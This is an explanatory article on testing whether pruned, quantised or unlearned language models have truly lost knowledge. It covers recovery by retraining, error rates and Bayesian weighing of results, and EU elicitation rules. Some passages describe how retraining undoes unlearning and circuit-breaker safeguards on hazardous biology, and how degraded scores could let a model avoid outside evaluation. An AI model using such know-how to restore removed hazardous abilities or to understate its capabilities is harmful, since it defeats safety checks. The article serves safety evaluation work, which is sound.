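Even intact models fail to express some of the knowledge they hold. *Inside-Out* (2025) measured knowledge by how well a scoring method ranks right answers above wrong ones. In three models, scores computed from internal activations revealed more knowledge than any score based on outputs, with an average relative gap of 40%. A quantised model could therefore miss a question even when a score computed from its activations still ranks the right answer first.

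The third clinical sign requires another test. An evaluator could supply the first token of each missed answer, much as a clinician gives the first sound of a word, and count how many answers the model completes. If the degraded model completes far more answers than a never-trained reference model given the same cues, much of the knowledge is still available.

### Why another study found knowledge preserved

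Von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *UNICOMP*. They tested pruning, quantisation and distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, on more than 40 datasets. They found that compression largely preserves factual recall but damages multi-step reasoning. When the pruning method WANDA set half of Llama-3.1-8B's weights to zero, the model kept 84% of its knowledge score but 40% of its reasoning score.

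Part of the conflict comes from the compression methods. Von Rad and colleagues tested 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations, and 8-bit weights with 8-bit activations, but not 4-bit activations. Rounding Llama's weights to 4 bits with a method called AWQ lowered its MMLU accuracy only from 61.4% to 61.2%, which doesn't contradict losses from a different kind of quantisation. Von Rad and colleagues' main models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, were also larger than the ones Sathyanarayanan and Xu used for closed-book questions.

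Von Rad and colleagues also tested the two abilities differently, measuring knowledge with multiple-choice questions and reasoning mainly with written solutions. The model could get knowledge questions right by recognising the answer, but it had to write long solutions to the mathematics problems. A lower mathematics score could therefore come from an accumulation of small errors or from unfinished solutions, as well as from lost reasoning ability.

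The scoring also makes knowledge look better preserved than it is, because it divides each compressed model's accuracy by the original's without correcting for guessing. A model that guessed every MMLU answer at random would score about 25%, which is 41% of the original Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy. The table shows the share of the original score that each compressed version kept, with and without a correction for guessing on MMLU.

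| Version | MMLU, uncorrected | MMLU, corrected | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WANDA, half the weights | 66% | 43% | 25% | 25% |
| WANDA, two in every four | 45% | 7% | 6% | 13% |
| SparseGPT, half the weights | 79% | 64% | 48% | 28% |
| AWQ, 4-bit weights | 100% | 100% | 95% | 73% |
| Minitron-Depth, distilled | 99% | 99% | 39% | 19% |

After correction, the first WANDA model kept less than half of its MMLU score, which is hard to call largely preserved. The second kept almost none of its MMLU score, although its overall knowledge score was still 61%. Both kinds of WANDA pruning delete half of the weights, but the fixed pattern of two in every four puts tighter limits on which ones can be kept.

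The same correction brings Sathyanarayanan and Xu's own multiple-choice results closer to their closed-book ones. Llama-3.2-3B's MMLU accuracy fell from 56.5% to 53.6%. This is a relative loss of 5% before correction and 9% after, compared with 10% on TriviaQA. For Qwen3-1.7B, the correction raises the loss from 8% to 14%, compared with 17% on TriviaQA.

Guessing doesn't fully explain why Minitron-Depth kept nearly all of its MMLU score but only 39% of its score on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. Its developers removed half of the original model's layers and then trained the smaller model to imitate the original on about 200 billion tokens, so it may have relearned facts that the removal had destroyed. Calibration text can also affect which abilities a pruned model keeps. Von Rad and colleagues improved pruned models' reasoning by up to 50% by choosing calibration text for that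 purpose.

A fair comparison would test the same compressed models on the same factual questions in both recognition and written-answer formats, and record which questions they miss in each. Averages across datasets can't show whether the preserved facts are mostly common ones. Model size also matters, since some of Wen and colleagues' smaller pruned models declined at least as much on recognition as on written answers.

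### Gaps left by unlearning

Unlearning can make a model fail on harmless questions it was meant to keep answering. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, looked for such questions that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly. They took keywords from harmful texts and had a language model write safe questions about them, such as how people use a chemical in farming. Another model graded the answers from 1 to 10. The table gives the share of these questions on which each unlearned model got the lowest grade. The original models got that grade on none of them.

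| Method | Lowest grade after unlearning | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAKL, a form of gradient ascent | 75.2% | 53.5% | 51.6% |
| RMU | 45.7% | 58.5% | 57.4% |
| LLMU, which also trains on mismatched answers | 38.5% | 53.5% | 51.2% |
| NPO with training on the retain set | 31.7% | 53.5% | 53.6% |

Ko and colleagues also report that the unlearned model's answers to up to 98.7% of another set of questions got the lowest grade. They trained a model to write questions that the unlearned model would answer badly, then kept the ones that produced the worst answers, so this figure doesn't estimate how often users would see failures. The keyword questions are fairer because nobody chose them for producing bad answers, although they cover only subjects close to the forgotten material.

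#### Whether the bad answers show loss

Many of the published answers look like failures to write out an answer. When asked how to wash your hands, the GAKL model correctly recommended soap, or sanitiser with at least 60% alcohol, then repeated "here" until the answer ended. The NPO model started a correct definition of a lethal dose, then repeated "1. a". Both models had at least part of the answer but could not continue.

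The LLMU model often gave readable but irrelevant answers. It answered a question about healthy teeth with a remark about eating raw fish. Its training had paired harmful prompts with irrelevant answers, so it may have learned to change the subject. By Harding and Sharadin's standard, such an answer isn't an attempt, and it is weak evidence about what the model knows about teeth. The RMU model's answers about viruses were mostly word fragments, which don't show whether it had lost the knowledge or just couldn't write about that subject.

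The failures may also depend more on how a question is worded than on its subject. Ko and colleagues' examples include questions about the "best way" to lose weight, catch a butterfly and wash your hands, and models failed the one about losing weight after three of the four methods. A follow-up on models that also handle images, *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), focuses on generic patterns that models learn from the answers in the forget set. An evaluator can test for this by rewording each failed question to ask for the same fact. If "Which foods help people lose weight?" gets a good answer, the wording caused the original failure.

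The timing of the damage to the LLMU model also suggests a general breakdown. After 600 training steps, it still gave harmful answers to 4% of the test prompts, and only 0.6% of its answers to the keyword questions got the lowest grade. By step 740, the harmful answers had stopped, but 38.5% of the keyword answers got the lowest grade. Training could have erased facts about many subjects in those 140 steps, but damage to the model's writing would more easily explain why so many answers failed at the same time.

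Ko and colleagues then fine-tuned the LLMU model on the harmless questions it had failed. Its average grade on the keyword questions rose from 3.5 to more than 7, but it had just trained on those questions, so it may have relearned the answers. The harmful answers are better evidence because they were not in the fine-tuning data. They returned for 10% of the prompts with one training method and for 90% with another, which pulled the model's outputs on the harmless questions back towards the original model's. The unlearned model had probably kept much of what it needed to give the harmful answers, although evaluators would need a never-trained reference model to show how much came from general knowledge. To test whether the model had lost the harmless answers, an evaluator could use Deeb and Roger's method of retraining on some of the failed questions and testing on others.

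## Weigh the results and report them

Any of these tests can miss knowledge that a model still has, or seem to find knowledge that it never had. An evaluator can estimate how often a test makes each error by running it on models known to have the knowledge and on models known to lack it. The evaluator can then use those error rates to work out how far the test's result should change the verdict.

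### Try the test on models whose state is known

Dorna, Mekala and colleagues built two such groups for *OpenUnlearning* (2025), using Llama-3.2-1B and TOFU, a dataset about invented authors. Thirty models learned the facts in the forget set, some from biographies and others from questions and answers or paraphrases. Another thirty were trained on similar text without those facts. A good test should give the first group higher scores. The researchers measured how well each test did this by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen model with the knowledge outscores a randomly chosen model without it. The AUC is 0.5 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one.

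ROUGE, a common measure of how many words an answer shares with the reference answer, had an AUC of only 0.79. One weakness is that an answer can match most of the reference and still get the fact wrong. For example, "The author was born in Oslo" shares five of its six words with "The author was born in Lisbon".

Dorna and colleagues turned the scores from such a test into a yes or no by choosing the cutoff that classified the most models correctly. Suppose the scores are above the cutoff for 24 of the 30 models that have the knowledge and 3 of the 30 that don't. The test then detects the knowledge in 80% of the models that have it and wrongly detects it in 10% of those that don't. Error rates measured on the same 60 models used to choose the cutoff will make the test look slightly too good, so it is safer to measure them on other models.

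These models learned the facts in a short course of extra training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) offers a more realistic case of missing knowledge. The researchers filtered hazardous biology out of the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. Their stronger filter removed every document that contained two or more terms from a list, cutting 8.4% of the main dataset. For comparison, they trained another model of the same design on the unfiltered data. Some relevant text may have slipped through the filter, so the filtered models may not be completely ignorant of the hazardous material.

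Retraining the filtered models on Wikipedia text did not improve their biology scores, which is the result a test should give when there is nothing to recover. The same retraining quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's activations on harmful text. Since the retraining text was not about hazardous biology, most of the recovered knowledge must already have been in the circuit-broken model.

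The filtered models also answered well when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. They could therefore understand the questions and respond to them, so their failures without the passage came from missing knowledge. Adding circuit breaking made models do badly even with the passage. Such a model has trouble using information on the subject, so its low score doesn't show what it knows.

#### False alarms

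O'Brien and colleagues also found several ways to raise a score without recovering knowledge. Always picking the longest option scores 46% on the WMDP biosecurity questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. They dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They then made a version that hides the options, measures the probability of each answer separately, and compares the results.

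Next, they searched for changes to the filtered models' activations that would produce right answers to 32 practice questions. These changes raised scores on the multiple-choice version of the test but not on the version with hidden options. The researchers suspect the models learned general tricks for multiple choice. Training on deliberately false biology often raised the filtered models' scores too, although false text should not teach true facts. An evaluator who saw either gain in an unlearned model could easily have reported it as hidden knowledge.

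#### Missed knowledge

Nothing kept the thirty models that learned the TOFU facts from stating them, but a pruned or unlearned model may hold facts that it can't state. A test that finds 80% of the facts a model can state may find a much smaller share of these, because they are harder to detect. Researchers can also create a known case of lost access by training a model to withhold an ability it has. Rounding a model's activations while leaving its weights unchanged creates another.

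### Work out what one result is worth

Bayes' rule combines a test's error rates with what the evaluator believed beforehand:

odds after the test = odds before × (chance of this result if the model has the knowledge / chance of this result if it doesn't)

Here is an invented example. A recovery test, such as brief retraining, succeeds on 80% of models that hold the knowledge and on 10% of models that never did. Before the test, the evaluator thinks that the two possibilities are equally likely. This is like drawing one model at random from 200, of which half hold the knowledge:

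| Result | Models with the knowledge | Models without it | Chance that a model with this result has the knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery succeeds | 80 | 10 | 80 / 90 = 89% |
| Recovery fails | 20 | 90 | 20 / 110 = 18% |

A success is fairly strong evidence that the knowledge is there. A failure makes it unlikely, but still leaves nearly one chance in five.

The starting odds matter as much as the test. Deeb and Roger found that three unlearning methods hid most of the information without removing it, so an evaluator who uses one of those methods should not start from even odds. If the evaluator starts with a 90% chance that the knowledge remains, the odds are 9 to 1. A failed recovery multiplies them by 0.2 / 0.9, which gives 2 to 1, or a 67% chance.

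The error rates are uncertain when they come from only a few models. If the 80% and 10% come from 24 successes in one group of 30 and 3 in another, the true rates could plausibly be 61% to 92% and 2% to 27%. Starting from even odds, the chance that the knowledge remains after a failure could then be from about 8% to 35%. "About 18%" is still a useful summary, but a report should also give the range.

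### Don't count the same failure twice

Suppose a second test has the same error rates and also finds no knowledge. If the two tests were independent, the second would detect 16 of the 20 models whose knowledge the first missed, and it would give a false alarm for 9 of the 90 others. That leaves 4 models with the knowledge and 81 without, so the chance that the knowledge remains falls to 4 / 85, or about 5%.

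But suppose both tests are reworded prompts. A model that can't respond to one rewording probably can't respond to another, so the second test might detect only 4 of the 20 missed models and give a false alarm for 3 of the 90 others. The chance is then 16 / (16 + 87), or about 16%, barely lower than after the first test. A run of similar failures can be misleading. Xu and colleagues' unlearned model failed four recovery tests before retraining restored its score.

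Successes can share a cause too. If the right option is often the longest, a model that has lost the ability can still do well on two multiple-choice tests with the same options by picking the longest one.

The evaluator can measure how much two tests' failures overlap by running both tests on the same models, already known to have kept or lost the ability, and counting how often they fail together. If there are too few such models, it is safer to count similar tests as one and spend the remaining effort on a different kind of test. For example, prompting and retraining are less likely to fail for the same reason than two sets of prompts are.

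### Be careful with error rates from other models

Most people can't afford to train dozens of large models to check a test, so they have to use error rates measured on smaller ones. Chen and colleagues repeated the two-group comparison with LLaVA-1.5-7B, which handles images as well as text. The table compares AUCs for similar tests in the two studies.

| Test | Dorna and colleagues, 1 billion weights | Chen and colleagues, 7 billion weights |
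|---|---|---|
| Truth Ratio, which compares the probabilities of right and wrong answers | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Probability of the right answer | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Word overlap (ROUGE) | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Min-K%++, which estimates whether a model has seen a text before | 0.81 | 0.59 |

Truth Ratio was much better than the plain probability in one study and clearly worse in the other. Min-K%++ went from fairly good to only slightly better than chance. The studies used different facts and different kinds of model, so model size may not be the reason. Even so, someone who chose a test by its AUC on the smaller model would have chosen the wrong one for the larger model.

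A partial remedy is to repeat the comparison on the model in question, teaching a few invented facts to only some copies of it. This takes much less compute than training new models from scratch.

### Match the pattern of results to a conclusion

One score rarely settles the question, but a pattern across several tests often can.

| Results | Conclusion | What could still overturn it |
|---|---|---|
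| Modest help brings the degraded model close to the intact one, while a never-trained reference with the same help stays low | Loss of access | The reference may be a poor match for the degraded model |
| Help recovers part of the drop, and the remaining questions fail in several different kinds of test | Partial loss | Stronger help might recover more |
| The score returns when the evaluator switches off a filter, a token limit or activation rounding that the product needs | Loss from the deployed system only | Someone may change those settings or run the weights elsewhere |
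| Prompts, easier formats and retraining on related facts recover no more than they do in the reference, while the model writes well and learns new facts normally | Loss from the weights | A method that nobody tried might work |
| Recovery fails but the model does badly at everything, or the score rises and there is no reference for comparison | Undecided | A better reference, or a less damaged copy of the model, might settle it |

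The claim that knowledge is gone from the weights needs the most evidence, because it depends on the failure of tests that would probably have succeeded if the knowledge were there. The model's general abilities must also be intact, because knowledge is hard to recover from a badly damaged model even if it is still there.

One model can also fit several rows. A pruned model might answer Arabic questions correctly again after seeing one solved example but still fail most Bengali questions. If the evaluator averages the scores for the two languages, the result looks like partial loss in both.

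### Who has to prove what

A company that wants to ship a compressed model has to show that the model gives usable answers under the conditions customers will face. Evidence that the model still holds the answers isn't enough, because the product doesn't work if the right answer turns up in one of ten attempts and the customer can't tell which one.

Someone who claims to have removed a hazardous ability must show that serious attempts to recover it fail. One right answer in ten attempts also undermines this claim, because an attacker may be able to check each attempt and keep the one that works. An ability that a model has but can't reliably show therefore counts against both claims. When the evidence is inconclusive, the company should treat the ability as lost, and the person claiming removal should treat it as still present.

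What counts as a serious attempt depends on who might try. If the weights are public, the attempt has to include retraining. If users can only send prompts, strong prompt attacks and many repeated attempts may be enough, as long as the weights stay secure. Removing knowledge from the weights gives little protection if the model can look it up. None of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood retraining combined with a passage containing the answer.

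The required certainty can be hard to reach. Suppose a developer starts from even odds and wants no more than a 1% chance that the knowledge remains. With a 10% false-alarm rate, one test that fails to recover the knowledge is enough only if the test detects more than 99% of models that have it. To establish that detection rate with 95% confidence, the developer would have to run the test on about 330 such models and detect the knowledge in every one. In practice, a developer can report which attacks failed and roughly estimate the remaining risk, but can rarely promise that the knowledge is gone.

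### What official guidance asks for

The European Commission released its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that don't follow it have to demonstrate compliance in another way, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The code's safety chapter is for providers of the most advanced models, so it won't cover most small compressed models, but its rules on elicitation are useful for any evaluator.

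The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces the text. Companies that sign the chapter agree to:

- use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art, to minimise the risk of underestimating a model or being deceived by it. The examples include more computing time, tools, better prompts and fine-tuning.
- match the elicitation skills of the people likely to misuse the model, and the tools and software it is expected to run with.
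- test their safeguards under attack, for example by fine-tuning, as thoroughly as their safety decision depends on those safeguards.
- give evaluators adequate access, including to activations, logits and the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. The chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.
- provide enough engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that make a model look less capable than it is.

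The second point helps determine how much assistance an evaluator should allow. For a hazardous ability, the evaluator should allow at least as much as a likely attacker could supply.

Low scores can also reduce the amount of checking. A company doesn't need independent outside evaluators for a risk if its model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one the company has already assessed. One of the conditions is that the model scores no higher on a set of quick benchmarks. A pruned or unlearned copy could meet that condition because it has lost access to an ability that a user could restore. The chapter also requires the company to have no reasonable grounds to think the risk is materially higher and to leave a wide safety margin for measurement error, which offers some protection. Reviewers should still ask whether the lower scores persisted under strong elicitation.

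METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, also calls for state-of-the-art elicitation, reproducible results and safety margins in its example safety framework (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares developers' reported practices with the EU rules. The practices it lists include setting flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and giving a model five attempts at a question in tests related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

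The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. One group of requests concerned safety, security and independent outside evaluations. The requests are legally binding, and if the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate a model itself.

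### What a report should state

A reader should be able to tell from the report what the evaluator tried and how hard. It should cover:

- the exact system, including the weights, numerical precision, software, hardware, decoding rule and any filters or tools
- the claim written down before testing, and any later changes to it
- the help allowed, with the full prompt and an account of how the evaluator chose it
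- the scores of the intact model and the never-trained reference with the same help, along with the chance level
- the budget for each test, such as the number of prompts, attempts, tokens and training steps
- every test that found nothing, and whether it worked on a model known to have the knowledge
- the remaining doubt, including error rates where the evaluator has them and the tests that nobody ran

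Readers need to know how much retraining was tried to judge what a failed recovery shows. "Retraining did not restore the ability" could describe ten minutes' work or a month's. O'Brien and colleagues report that their attacks used 305 million tokens of relevant text and took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so a reader can judge whether an attacker could do more.

Raw outputs also help reveal scoring errors. The EU code asks companies to give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and to explain how they scored the answers and elicited the model's abilities. Five samples can expose a scoring script that misreads nearly every answer, but finding a rarer fault takes more samples.

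The firm that rounded its catalogue model to 4 bits could report its results like this (the figures are invented):

> We tested the catalogue model with 4-bit weights on the software and hardware that our customers will use. We limited outputs to 200 tokens and used one fixed prompt with five solved examples, which we chose using 50 other products. The model gave the right warranty period for 143 of 250 products (57%). With the same prompt, the 16-bit weights got 228 right (91%), and a 4-bit copy from before the catalogue training got 30 right (12%). We read 50 random outputs and found no marking errors. Raising the limit to 1,000 tokens produced one more right answer. We then trained a small added component for 200 steps on 150 of the 250 products. Accuracy on the other 100 went from 57% to 59%, which is within sampling error. We conclude that rounding caused a partial loss that these measures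 do not repair, and we will not ship this version. We did not check whether the same retraining can restore warranty periods that a model is known to hold, and we did not train probes or try longer retraining, so some of the missing warranty periods may still be in the 4-bit weights.
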